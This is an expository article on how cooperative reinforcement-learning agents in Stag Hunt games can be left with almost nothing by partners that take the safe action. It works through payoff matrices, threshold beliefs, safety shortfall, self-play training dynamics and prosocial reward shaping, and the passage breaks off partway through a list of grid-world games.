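# Exploitability of cooperative reinforcement-learning agents in Stag Hunt games

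## The Stag Hunt, learning agents and the partners they may meet

The Stag Hunt is a two-player game in which each player chooses between a risky action, which scores well only if the other player also takes it, and a safe action, which scores less but does not need the other's help. Philosophers and economists use it as a model of cooperation that depends on trust, and computer scientists use it to test reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the highest score. These agents often learn to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, which can leave them exposed to a partner that does not. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, measured this exposure in a tournament of 100-round games. A learner that used a standard training algorithm averaged 99.53 points out of a possible 100 with its own copy,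 but only 0.13 against a partner that took the safe action in almost every round. It could have scored about 25 against that partner by taking the safe action too. The partner scored 74.84, about 25 points less than the learner's copy had earned by cooperating.

### The story and the payoffs

The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of men set out to catch a deer, and each knows that the hunt will succeed only if he stays at his post. When a hare runs past one of them, he chases it, caring little that his companions lose their meal.

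In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) spells out the assumptions that turn Rousseau's story into a game: each hunter has only two options, nobody can catch a deer alone, and the chance of catching a hare does not depend on what anyone else does. Rousseau put no values on the deer or the hare, but Skyrms gives a hare the value 3, a share of the deer 4, and a lone deer hunt 0. He also allows a variant in which hunting hare is worth somewhat more when the other player hunts deer, because the hare hunter then has no competition. Roman and colleagues use a matrix of this kind, with payoffs from 0 to 1.

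| Payoff to the player | Partner hunts stag | Partner takes hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts stag | R = 1 | S = 0 |
| Player takes hare | T = 0.75 | P = 0.25 |

The game is symmetric, so exchanging the roles gives the partner's payoffs. The letters stand for reward, sucker, temptation and punishment. These names come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, as do the terms "cooperating" for hunting stag and "defecting" for taking hare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the defining condition of a Stag Hunt as R > {T, P} > S. Joint stag hunting is the best outcome for a player, hunting stag alone is the worst, and the two hare payoffs lie in between. The order of the hare payoffs does not matter to the definition, since a second hare hunter may raise or lower the first one's payoff.

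### Equilibria, risk and guarantees

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the partner does. If the partner hunts stag, the best response is stag (1 against 0.75). If the partner takes hare, the best response is hare (0.25 against 0). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The game has three: both players hunt stag, both take hare, or each tosses a fair coin to choose. Against a partner who tosses a coin, stag earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average and hare earns 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5, so neither player gains by switching.

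When a game has several equilibria, players need some way to rank them. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player at least as high a payoff and some player a higher one. In the matrix above, joint stag hunting payoff-dominates joint hare hunting, 1 to 0.25. The risk-dominant action is the one that does better for a player who has no idea what the partner will do and so treats the two possibilities as equally likely. In a symmetric game, hare is risk-dominant if T + P > R + S. This holds for Skyrms's payoffs, since 3 + 3 > 4 + 0, but the matrix above gives an exact tie, since 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 + 0.

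Such ties are fairly common in the machine-learning literature. Long's thesis on cooperation among learning agents, *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), uses R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, which also balance, although Long describes hare as the risk-dominant choice. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) uses 4, 1, 3 and 2 in the same order, and these balance too. Checking this sum matters before applying a result from one Stag Hunt to another, because a learner that learns to play stag on a balanced matrix may well fail to do so where the payoffs favour hare.

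The maximin value is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the partner does. A player that hunts stag may earn 0, while taking hare always earns at least 0.25. Mixing the two does not raise the guarantee, because a player that hunts stag with probability p earns only 0.25 × (1 − p) against a partner that takes hare. The maximin value is therefore P = 0.25 per round, or 25 points over 100 rounds. Roman and colleagues call the same quantity the minimax value.

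Whether a player should aim for this guarantee is debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that maximin reasoning suits zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and a rational opponent tries to keep the player's score down. In a Stag Hunt, a rational partner may be happy to see the player do well. This is a good objection to always taking hare, but a weaker reason to ignore the worst case, because it assumes that the partner wants a high score for itself and expects the player to hunt stag.

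### How the Prisoner's Dilemma differs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by defecting even against a partner who is certain to cooperate. With the payoffs Roman and colleagues use for that game (R = 0.75, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 0.25), defecting earns 1 instead of 0.75 against a cooperator, and 0.25 instead of 0 against a defector. So a self-interested player defects in a single round whatever it expects its partner to do, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Long attributes defection in the Stag Hunt to fear of a non-cooperative partner, and defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma to both fear and greed. Fear corresponds to P > S, which holds in both games, and greed to T > R, which holds only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, a player who takes hare against a stag hunter gives up R − T = 0.25. An agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma must guard against any self-interested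 partner, whereas a stag hunter is safe with one that trusts it to hunt stag.

### How an agent learns to play

A reinforcement-learning agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, which in the Stag Hunt is the payoff. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. For a single round of the Stag Hunt, the policy is one number, the probability of hunting stag.

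Policy-gradient methods adjust the agent's action probabilities directly. The agent plays, compares the reward that followed each action with an average, and shifts its probabilities slightly towards the actions that did better. Suppose the partner hunts stag 80% of the time. Stag then earns 0.8 on average and hare earns 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, so the updates tend to make stag more likely. If the partner hunts stag only 30% of the time, stag earns 0.3 and hare 0.4, and the same updates push towards hare. The probability of the partner hunting stag at which the direction reverses, called the threshold belief, depends only on the payoffs. Two agents with identical learning rules can end up at opposite equilibria because they met different partners early on.

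Under independent learning, each agent runs its own updates and treats the other player as part of its environment. This is simple and needs no access to the partner's rewards or internal workings. But the environment keeps changing. As Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Price of Paranoia*, every update by one agent changes the mix of actions the other faces.

Who the partner is during training and testing therefore matters a good deal. In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself, as it did when it scored 99.53 points in the tournament. In cross-play, it plays with agents that were trained separately, as it did when it scored 0.13. Some papers also use "self-play" more loosely, for any setting where all agents run the same learning algorithm. A high self-play score in the Stag Hunt shows that two copies coordinate on stag, but not what either copy would do if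 its partner took hare, because in those games the partner almost never does.

A one-shot game has a single round, so there is no history to react to, whereas in a repeated game a policy can depend on earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Against a partner that always takes hare, it would earn nothing in the first round and 0.25 in each of the other 99, a total of 24.75. The learner's 0.13 points correspond to taking hare about once in every two 100-round games, so it hardly reacted to its partner's moves, although the repeated game allowed it to.

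Repetition can also turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Skyrms takes a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, and supposes that after each round there is a 60% chance of another. The players choose between two strategies for the whole series: always defect, or use a trigger strategy, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. Two trigger players expect 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 points each. A defector who meets a trigger player gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, an expected total of 7, while the trigger player expects 4. Two defectors expect 5 each. These totals satisfy the condition for a Stag Hunt, with the trigger strategy in the place of stag. The problem of trusting a partner to cooperate can therefore arise in repeated games whose single rounds are not Stag Hunts.

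### Partners that take hare

A hare player is a partner that takes hare in every round, for whatever reason. A stag hunter paired with one gets 0 instead of the 0.25 it would have got by taking hare. The partner's reason doesn't change this immediate loss, but it affects what the partner is likely to do later and how the learner should respond.

A malicious partner is an adversary in the strict sense, one that makes the learner's payoff as low as possible even at its own expense. Against a stag hunter it takes hare, which cuts the hunter's payoff from 1 to 0 and the partner's own by 0.25. The philosopher Philip Pettit has described a different kind of harmful defector, the "foul-dealer", who gains by defecting and leaves cooperators worse off than if everyone had defected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the foul-dealer with a lone holdout in a vote that requires unanimity,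 who also leaves the others worse off than universal defection would but loses considerably by doing so. Taking hare against a stag hunter resembles the holdout's behaviour, because it leaves the hunter below the mutual-defection payoff P and the defector below the mutual-cooperation payoff R.

No partner can profit from a stag hunter's trust in this game. The highest payoff in the matrix is 1, and a partner can get it only by hunting stag as well, even with repeated play and clever timing. Roman and colleagues distinguish adversaries from exploitative agents, which pursue their own reward and reduce someone else's only as a side effect, and they warn that their safety method does not protect against exploitative agents. That warning matters in games where partners can divide the gains of cooperation unequally. In the Stag Hunt, a purely self-interested partner has the most reason to cooperate.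 *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* goes further and concludes that the game has no exploitative counter-strategy to guard against. This is correct about profit, but the tournament result shows that a partner can still deprive a learner of nearly all its payoff without gaining anything itself.

The second kind of partner has learned the safe equilibrium. It takes hare because its past partners did, or because its training made it cautious, and hare is its best response to the play it expects. Such partners arise without any hostile intent from the designer. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) compared ordinary learning agents with agents modelled on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. In a one-off Stag Hunt, most pairings settled on stag, but pairs of ordinary agents settled on hare in every setting. In *Strategically Robust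 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), agents moved around a 9 × 9 grid and gathered resources before playing. Strongly risk-averse agents settled on hare, with a team return of about 20, while less risk-averse agents reached stag, with a team return of about 60.

Once a population has settled on hare, it tends to stay there. Skyrms notes that when nearly everyone takes hare, hare also pays best, so gradual adaptation leads back to it after any small disturbance. Random mistakes can eventually tip the whole group to stag, but they can also tip it back, and in the models Skyrms reviews, the population spends almost all its time on hare when mistakes are rare. These models do not rule out cooperation in practice, and Skyrms also cites experiments in which people hunted stag despite the risk. But the models suggest that a learner paired with strangers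 is likely to meet some who take hare by default.

A third kind of partner takes hare by accident. Learning agents explore by trying actions at random to learn their payoffs, so an agent that otherwise hunts stag will occasionally take hare. Errors in carrying out a decision have the same effect. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* models these errors as a fixed chance that a player's chosen action flips to the other one. Switching to hare in defense can easily reduce the learner's payoff more than the accidental defections do. If the partner intends stag every time but takes hare by mistake in 5% of rounds, hunting stag earns the learner 0.95 per round, while switching to hare earns 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725.

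Finally, a partner may aim to score more than the learner, in which case only the difference between their payoffs matters to it. If the learner hunts stag, the partner finishes 0.75 ahead by hunting hare and level by hunting stag. If the learner hunts hare, the partner finishes level by hunting hare and 0.75 behind by hunting stag. Hare is therefore the better action in either case, and mutual stag hunting is no longer an equilibrium. Such a partner need not bear the learner any ill will, but it is an adversary, like the malicious partner, because it gives up 0.25 of its own payoff to lower a stag-hunting learner's payoff by 1. Partners that have learned the safe equilibrium, or that explore or make mistakes, are not adversaries.

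A learner cannot tell from a single round in which its partner takes hare whether the partner slipped, is cautious or is malicious. Ganguly and colleagues point out that a learner that simply maximises its expected reward cannot distinguish an accidental defection during exploration from a hostile change of policy. A longer record helps to identify a partner that slips now and then, but it is much less useful for separating a cautious partner from a malicious one, since both may take hare in every round. The learner might be able to tell those two apart only if it kept hunting stag for a while, losing reward as it did so, and the partner could still learn from this.

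## Working out from the payoffs how much a stag hunter can lose

The four payoffs R, S, T and P determine how much a stag hunter can lose, whatever the partner's reason for taking hare. A designer usually knows these payoffs before training starts.

### Two meanings of "exploitable"

In one common usage, a pair of strategies is exploitable if either player could earn more by switching strategies while the other player's strategy stays the same. Best-response exploitability is the sum of the most each player could gain by switching. It is zero at any Nash equilibrium, including when both players hunt stag.

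Exploitability can also mean that an opponent could push a player's payoff below its maximin value, the most the player could have guaranteed itself. The safety shortfall is the maximin value minus the player's payoff against its worst possible opponent. In a Stag Hunt the maximin value is P, and a stag hunter's worst opponent takes hare and leaves it with S, so the shortfall is P − S per round. This is the lone-hunter loss, which is how much less a player gets from hunting stag than from taking hare when its partner takes hare. Roman and colleagues use a graded version of the idea, in which a strategy is epsilon-safe if no opponent can push its expected payoff more than epsilon below the maximin value. With their payoffs, always hunting stag is epsilon-safe only if epsilon is at least 0.25.

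In a two-player zero-sum game such as heads-up poker, a strategy pair with zero best-response exploitability also has zero safety shortfall, because an opponent can harm a player only by gaining itself. In a Stag Hunt, an opponent can also harm a player by switching to a strategy that lowers its own payoff. All three equilibria of Roman and colleagues' matrix have zero best-response exploitability, but the safety shortfall is 0.25 for a player who hunts stag, 0.125 for one who tosses a coin and zero for one who takes hare.

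When the learner in the tournament played with a copy of itself, it scored within 0.47 points of the maximum, so neither player could have gained more than that by switching. A test that measures only best-response exploitability would therefore have passed the learner, even though its safety shortfall was at least 24.87 of the 25 points it could have guaranteed itself.

Roman and colleagues claim in their first proposition that, for any Nash equilibrium and any epsilon, some strategy within epsilon of the equilibrium strategy is epsilon-safe. The equilibrium in which both players hunt stag is a counterexample. If epsilon is 0.1, a strategy within epsilon of always hunting stag hunts hare at most 10% of the time, so it earns at most 0.025 against a hare player, but a 0.1-safe strategy would have to earn at least 0.15. In the proof, they assume that the opponent plays its own best response,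 when they should assume it plays the action that hurts the learner most. Their later guarantee, for learners whose beliefs stay close to expecting an adversary, does not rely on this step.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* reports the same gap in grid-world agents. Agents that had learned to hunt stag together lost a sharply growing share of their return as the perturbations to their partner's behaviour grew stronger, while agents that had settled on hare kept most of theirs. Both groups had reached an equilibrium, so testing for equilibrium would not have distinguished them. The stag hunters started with about three times the return, however, so they may still have finished with more points despite losing a larger share.

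### The threshold belief

Let q be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then earns qR + (1 − q)S on average, and taking hare earns qT + (1 − q)P. The difference between them is

q(R − T) − (1 − q)(P − S).

Stag is the better choice when this is positive, which happens when q is above the threshold belief

q* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

The lone-hunter loss, P − S, is how much a player loses by hunting stag instead of hare when its partner hunts hare. R − T is how much the player gains by hunting stag instead of hare when its partner hunts stag. Because the game is symmetric, R − T is also how much the partner loses by defecting to hare against a stag hunter. Stag is worth hunting if the odds that the partner will join exceed (P − S) to (R − T).

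Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, derive a more general formula for agents that also care about their partner's reward, and it reduces to this one for a selfish agent. They point out that the threshold depends on S and T, payoffs that never occur once both players have settled on the same action, so a designer cannot calculate it from the scores of a settled pair. In a footnote, they mistakenly call stag risk-dominant when the threshold is above 0.5. Hare is risk-dominant in that case, because stag is the better choice only if the partner is more likely than not to hunt stag.

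Ganguly and colleagues use a shorter formula, (P − S) / (R − S), which is correct for their game because hare always gives the same payoff there. Applied to Roman and colleagues' matrix, it would give 0.25 instead of 0.5. Economists often report the complement of the threshold, 1 − q*, which is the highest probability of the partner taking hare at which stag is still the best choice. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), an experiment with human subjects, calls this the "basin of attraction" of stag. If hare gives a guaranteed payoff of K in that game, the basin is (70 − K)/60, so raising K from 40 to 55 shrinks it from 0.5 to 0.25. The paper also cites earlier evidence that people choose stag more often when the basin is larger.

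### What an adversary gives up

Suppose the learner hunts stag with probability p. If its partner switches from stag to hare, the learner's expected payoff falls by p(R − S) + (1 − p)(T − P). This is never negative as long as T is at least P, so the partner hurts the learner most by hunting hare, whatever the value of p. Peysakhovich and Lerer include this condition in their definition of a Stag Hunt. The looser definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows T below P. In that case a partner could hurt a hare hunter by hunting stag, so hunting hare would no longer guarantee P. The formulas for loss and shortfall here assume that T is at least P.

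In a single round, the worst adversary is a hare player. Over many rounds, an adversary facing a learner that reacts to its moves might do more damage by first hunting stag, so that the learner hunts stag more often. But it can never push the learner's payoff in any one round more than P − S below the safe payoff.

When a partner switches to hare against a stag hunter, the hunter's payoff falls by R − S. The hunter could avoid only P − S of this loss by playing hare too. No learner can avoid losing the other R − P if its partner will not cooperate. In the tournament, the learner lost 99.4 points by meeting the hare player instead of its copy, and playing hare could have saved it only about 25 of them. The hare player also gave up about 25 points, or about one for each point the learner could have saved.

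In general, the learner suffers (P − S)/(R − T) points of avoidable loss for each point the adversary sacrifices. This ratio equals the odds in the threshold rule. When the threshold is high, the learner therefore needs a very reliable partner, and a hostile partner gives up little relative to the damage it does.

### Payoffs in published Stag Hunts

Published matrices differ widely in both respects. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the game with a lone-hunter payoff of −10, and *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same matrix. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) uses a milder matrix. Peysakhovich and Lerer fix R at 2 and both hare payoffs at 1, and vary S. The table includes calculations for S = 0 and S = −5 as examples of their game.

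| Source | Payoffs (R, S, T, P) | Partner's cost of defecting (R − T) | Lone-hunter loss (P − S) | Threshold belief | Loss as a share of the payoff range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman and colleagues | 1, 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| *Governing Strategic Dynamics* | 5, 0, 3, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Peysakhovich and Lerer, with S = 0 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ganguly and colleagues | 5, −5, 2, 2 | 3 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
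| Peysakhovich and Lerer, with S = −5 | 2, −5, 1, 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Tang and colleagues; Qiao and colleagues | 4, −10, 3, 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The lone-hunter losses cannot be compared directly across rows because the payoff units are arbitrary. Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten multiplies the loss by ten without changing how anyone should play. Dividing the loss by the payoff range, R − S, removes the units. Roman and colleagues make the same correction to their safety guarantee. A policy that is 0.1-safe on a scale from 0 to 1 may fall 1.4 points short in the game with payoffs from −10 to 4.

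The losses rank differently as shares of each game's payoff range. The loss of 11 in Tang and colleagues' game is 79% of the range, while the loss of 6 in the game with payoffs 2, −5, 1 and 1 is 86%. Another unit-free measure divides the lone-hunter loss by R − P, the gain from a successful joint hunt over both players hunting hare. By this measure, one lone hunt cancels the gains from six successful hunts in the game with payoffs 2, −5, 1 and 1, nearly four in Tang and colleagues' game, and a third of the gain from one hunt in Roman and colleagues' game.

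The threshold does not measure the size of the loss either. The top three games in the table all have a threshold of 0.5, but their losses vary from a quarter to half of the payoff range. The threshold equals the loss as a fraction of the payoff range only when T equals P.

### When hare pays more because the partner hunts stag

In Roman and colleagues' matrix, hunting hare has a higher payoff when the partner hunts stag than when the partner also hunts hare, but in Ganguly and colleagues' matrix its payoff is always 2. The threshold formula applies to both kinds of game, but several defences behave quite differently in them.

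One defence is to take hare at first and later risk only what the learner has won above P. A learner taking hare wins T − P whenever its partner hunts stag, which is 0.5 per round in Roman and colleagues' matrix. If T equals P, it wins nothing above P, so a learner that starts with no budget and risks only its winnings would never hunt stag.

Having T above P also lets a learner taking hare infer its partner's action from its own payoff, whereas with T equal to P it has to observe the action directly or hunt stag to find out. Promises are less informative when T is above P, though, because a partner that intends to take hare earns more if the learner hunts stag, which gives it a reason to promise stag falsely.

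Ganguly and colleagues' risk-sensitive algorithm damps the learning updates that follow stag but not those that follow hare, on the grounds that the payoff from hare does not vary with the partner's choice. That is not true in Roman and colleagues' matrix, where the payoff from hare varies by 0.5 and the payoff from stag by 1. Whether the hare payoff varies also matters for prosocial agents, which train on a weighted mix of their own reward and their partner's. By Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula, such an agent has no reason to prefer hare, whatever it believes about its partner, once the weight on the partner's reward reaches (P − S)/(T − S). Here T and P are the payoffs from hare when the partner chooses stag and hare respectively, and S is the payoff from choosing stag alone. This threshold is one third in Roman and colleagues' matrix. When T equals P it is 1, so the agent would have to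 ignore its own reward entirely.

### Groups that need everyone

In some larger Stag Hunts, the hunt succeeds only if every player joins. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) use a four-player version in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*. Each player earns 10 if all four hunt stag, a player who hunts hare always earns 3, and a player who hunts stag in a failed hunt earns 0. Hunting stag therefore has a higher expected payoff than hunting hare when the probability that all three partners join is above 0.3. If each partner independently hunts stag with probability r, this requires r³ > 0.3, or r above about 0.67.

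The ten-player game in Ilami and Heydari (2026), *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, pays 20 for a successful stag hunt, 12 for hare and 0 for a failed hunt. For stag to have the higher expected payoff, each partner's reliability r must satisfy r⁹ > 0.6, which means about 94% or more. With the same payoffs, 84% would be enough in a four-player game and 60% in a two-player game.

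Both figures hold only if the partners act independently, which is doubtful for artificial agents. Ilami and Heydari's ten players are copies of one language model with the same prompt, so they may well hunt stag or take hare together. If they always did the same thing, 60% reliability would be enough. But if partners tend to fail on different occasions, they must be more reliable than if they acted independently. A designer who doesn't know how the failures coincide can add up the partners' separate chances of failing, which raises the required reliability to about 77% for the four-player game and 96% for the ten-player game.

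Partners' average reliability doesn't protect a stag hunter if one of them always takes hare, because the hunt then fails every time. A defector in the ten-player game gives up 8 per round, and if the other nine keep hunting stag, each of them loses 12 compared with taking hare. In El Mir and colleagues' experiments with such a defector, the other players still chose stag half the time.

### Harsher games and the learners that reach stag in them

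Ordinary learners seldom reach stag in games with a high threshold. If two policy-gradient learners start with probabilities of hunting stag drawn uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, both start below the threshold with probability q*². Hare then has the higher expected payoff for each of them and both drift towards it, so the chance that they reach stag is at most 1 − q*². Tang and colleagues prove an equivalent bound for games in which hare is risk-dominant. The bound is 51% for Ganguly and colleagues' payoffs and 16% for the matrix with S at −10. Tang and colleagues also trained agents with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method, on games with S between −5 and −100. The agents rarely reached stag, and they did so less often in games with a lower S.

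Plain learners that hunt stag therefore tend to come from games where hunting alone loses little compared with what the partner gives up by defecting. This accidentally protects them from large losses, and methods that promote cooperation weaken that protection. Tang and colleagues' method trains agents on many versions of the game with randomly drawn payoffs, then tests the policies on the original. With ten draws, the chance that at least one policy pair hunts stag is over 99%, however harsh the original game is. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026), each learner took account of how its actions shape its partner's learning, which raised the share of starting points that led to stag from 27% to 43%. In *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026), where players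 choose a degree of commitment to stag, a modified update rule raised the number of successful starting points from 36 to all 81.

Neither these methods nor prosocial training changes what a lone hunter earns in the original game, but prosocial training lowers how likely the partner must be to hunt stag before the learner does too. In the game with payoffs 2, −5, 1 and 1, this threshold falls from 0.86 to 0.43 for an agent that weighs its partner's reward equally with its own. If the partner hunts stag 43% of the time, the agent itself earns about −2 per round by hunting stag, compared with 1 for taking hare.

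On the matrix with S at −10, Qiao and colleagues found that three established learning methods ended near the hare payoff of 1. Their own method, which also learns how much weight to give the partner's losses, averaged 3.99 out of 4. When they paired it with learners of the other three kinds, it settled on hare and earned 1, so an agent can adapt to such partners while it is still learning. A policy frozen after reaching 3.99 could not adapt and would earn about −10 per round against a hare player.

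## Why training produces hunters that do not react to defection

Reinforcement learners learn to hunt stag by training with partners that hunt stag. They almost never encounter partners that hunt hare during this training, so the final policy usually doesn't respond to one. This is the most likely reason the learner in Roman and colleagues' tournament hardly reacted to the hare player.

### How two learners settle on stag or hare

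Suppose two independent policy-gradient learners repeatedly play a one-shot Stag Hunt, hunting stag with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Each learner's updates move it towards stag when its partner's probability of hunting stag is above the threshold belief, and towards hare when it is below. The updates are larger the further that probability is from the threshold.

If both learners start with a probability of hunting stag above the threshold, stag gives each a higher expected reward than hare. Both then hunt stag more often, which raises its expected reward further, and both probabilities climb to 1. If both start below the threshold, the same feedback lowers both probabilities to 0.

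When one learner starts above the threshold and the other below, the frequent hunter hunts less because its partner mostly takes hare, and the other learner hunts more because its partner hunts often. With plain gradient steps of equal size, the gap between their probabilities of hunting stag, p₁ and p₂, shrinks while the average moves away from the threshold. The pair therefore ends at stag if the average starts above the threshold, and at hare if it starts below. With a threshold of 0.5, starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 lead to stag, but 0.7 and 0.2 lead to hare.

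An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. If the starting probabilities are uniform and independent, stag's basin under this rule covers 50% of starting points on Roman and colleagues' matrix, 18% on Ganguly and colleagues', and 1.4% on the matrix with S at −10. The upper bounds given earlier for the last two are much higher because Tang and colleagues count every pair with at least one learner above the threshold as a possible success.

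Other learning rules can lead to different outcomes, but only when one agent starts above the threshold and the other starts below it. Peysakhovich and Lerer show this with a more general model, in which each agent holds a belief about its partner, plays the best response to that belief, and shifts the belief towards what the partner did. The agents still reach stag if both start above the threshold and hare if both start below it.

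In games where a hunt takes several moves, the payoffs predict the outcome less well. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, trained pairs of independent learners in eight versions of a hunt on a 5 × 5 grid. Each agent earned 25 for a joint catch and 2 for a plant, and lost 1 for meeting the stag alone. By the threshold formula, hunting is worthwhile if the partner joins with a probability above about 12%. But in three versions, all with a stag that moved at random, the pairs settled on gathering plants and rarely earned more than 4 between them, out of a possible 50. Training for twelve times as long with tuned settings did not help.

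The agents could learn to hunt in these versions. When Yasir and colleagues removed the reward for plants during the first half of training and then restored it, the pairs earned far more reward than they could have from plants alone. Two agents moving at random seldom land on a wandering stag together, so early in training the chance that a partner would join a hunt was probably below 12%.

### What training leaves out

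Peysakhovich and Lerer deliberately give their matrix-game agents one-shot policies, which cannot depend on earlier rounds. They argue that joint hunting is already an equilibrium of the single round, so strategies that depend on history cannot lead to a better outcome. The argument holds for the best outcome, but the restriction also means that an agent can respond to a defecting partner only through further learning.

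Agents with a memory could respond to defection, but self-play gives them little reason to learn how. In one variant from *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, each learner observes the last two rounds, which gives 16 possible histories. The learners choose at random in 30% of rounds at first, a rate that falls towards 1%, and half of these random choices are hare. If a pair has settled on stag and explores at the 1% rate, each learner plays hare in 0.5% of rounds. Its partner would therefore see it play hare twice in a row about once in 40,000 rounds, and each experiment lasted only 50,000. Against a partner that always plays hare, a learner would face this history in every round from the third onwards.

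The few defections that do occur in training also teach the learner to ignore defection. A partner that took hare while exploring will almost certainly hunt stag in the next round, so hunting stag again earns more reward than switching to hare. More self-play would strengthen this habit, because ignoring defection is the right response to the partners that self-play provides.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators have to respond to defection, because otherwise a partner could profit by defecting. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) tracks how often learners in that game reach the trigger strategy, which stops cooperating once the partner defects. For a range of discount factors, between 1/16 and 3/4 of starting points lead to this strategy. A trigger player loses only one round to a partner that always defects. In the Stag Hunt, unconditional hunting is already stable, so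 self-play does not push learners towards a trigger strategy.

If missing experience is the cause, adding hare partners to training should change the policy. Tang and colleagues trained an agent with memory against four varied partners in a ten-round Stag Hunt. It then took hare in an average of 6.4 rounds against a hare player, compared with 0.7 against a partner that always hunted stag. This supports the explanation, but training with varied partners does not guarantee a response, since results against the hare player differed widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 4.3 rounds).

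### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

Designers often freeze a policy when they deploy it. A frozen policy that always hunts stag loses P − S in every round against a hare player. An agent that keeps learning loses only until it adapts, but adapting can take a long time.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, derive an equation that helps to estimate the delay. They study actor-critic learning, in which one part of the agent estimates the value of each action and another part adjusts the policy accordingly. Let z be the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of stag and hare. With time measured in units of the policy's learning rate,

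dz/dt = D − ηz.

D is the current advantage of stag over hare, and η is the strength of a bonus for keeping the policy random. Geng and colleagues apply the equation to Matching Pennies and to a Prisoner's Dilemma with a changing environment. In a Stag Hunt whose players have no memory, D is R − T when the partner hunts stag and −(P − S) when the partner hunts hare.

Without the bonus, z is the sum of all past advantages. After hunting with its copy for t steps, a learner needs t(R − T)/(P − S) steps against a hare player before it is as likely to take hare as stag. On Roman and colleagues' matrix, this equals t steps. With the bonus, old advantages fade and z levels off near (R − T)/η. Against a hare player, the learner then returns to even odds in ln(1/q*)/η steps, where q* is the threshold belief, however long it trained.

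That comes to 0.69/η on Roman and colleagues' matrix and 0.09/η on the matrix with S at −10. An agent that keeps learning abandons stag soonest in the games where hunting alone has the lowest payoff. These calculations assume accurate estimates for both actions, but a settled hunter seldom tries hare. Its estimate for hare may therefore be out of date, which could make the real delay longer.

### Prosocial training

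Peysakhovich and Lerer asked how a designer who controls only one of two learners could bring the pair to stag. Their answer was to change that agent's reward. A prosocial agent with weight α maximises

U = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward.

At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it weighs both rewards equally, and at 1 it ignores its own.

Their theorem states that raising either player's α enlarges the basin of attraction of joint stag hunting. Once either player's α is high enough, joint stag hunting is the only outcome that attracts the pair from beliefs short of certainty. To prove this, they replace the payoffs with U in the comparison between stag and hare, which changes the agent's threshold to

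[(P − S) − α(T − S)] / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

The threshold falls as α rises, because the agent now counts how much its hunting helps the partner and how much its defection would hurt the partner. When the threshold reaches zero, the agent hunts stag whatever it expects the partner to do. A partner that learns will then hunt stag too, since that is the best response to an agent that always hunts it. One prosocial agent can therefore be enough for both to hunt stag, but this argument fails if the partner does not learn. The result extends to symmetric games with more than two strategies if every pair of strategies forms a Stag Hunt.

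In the matrix experiments, selfish pairs of policy-gradient learners did badly when hunting alone was heavily penalized. Making one agent prosocial (α = 0.5) helped almost as much as making both prosocial, but neither change guaranteed that the agents would hunt stag.

The results were less encouraging in groups of five. When four agents were each linked only to a fifth, central agent, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. But when every agent was linked to every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a "weak-link" game, each of five players chose an effort from 0 to 5 and earned a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus their own effort. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial and the multiple was high.

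Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained neural networks on games that require sequences of moves. Three of them took place on a 5 × 5 grid:

- In Markov Stag Hunt, a plant paid 1 point and a joint catch paid each agent 5. An agent that met the stag alone lost points, and the stag moved towards the nearest agent.
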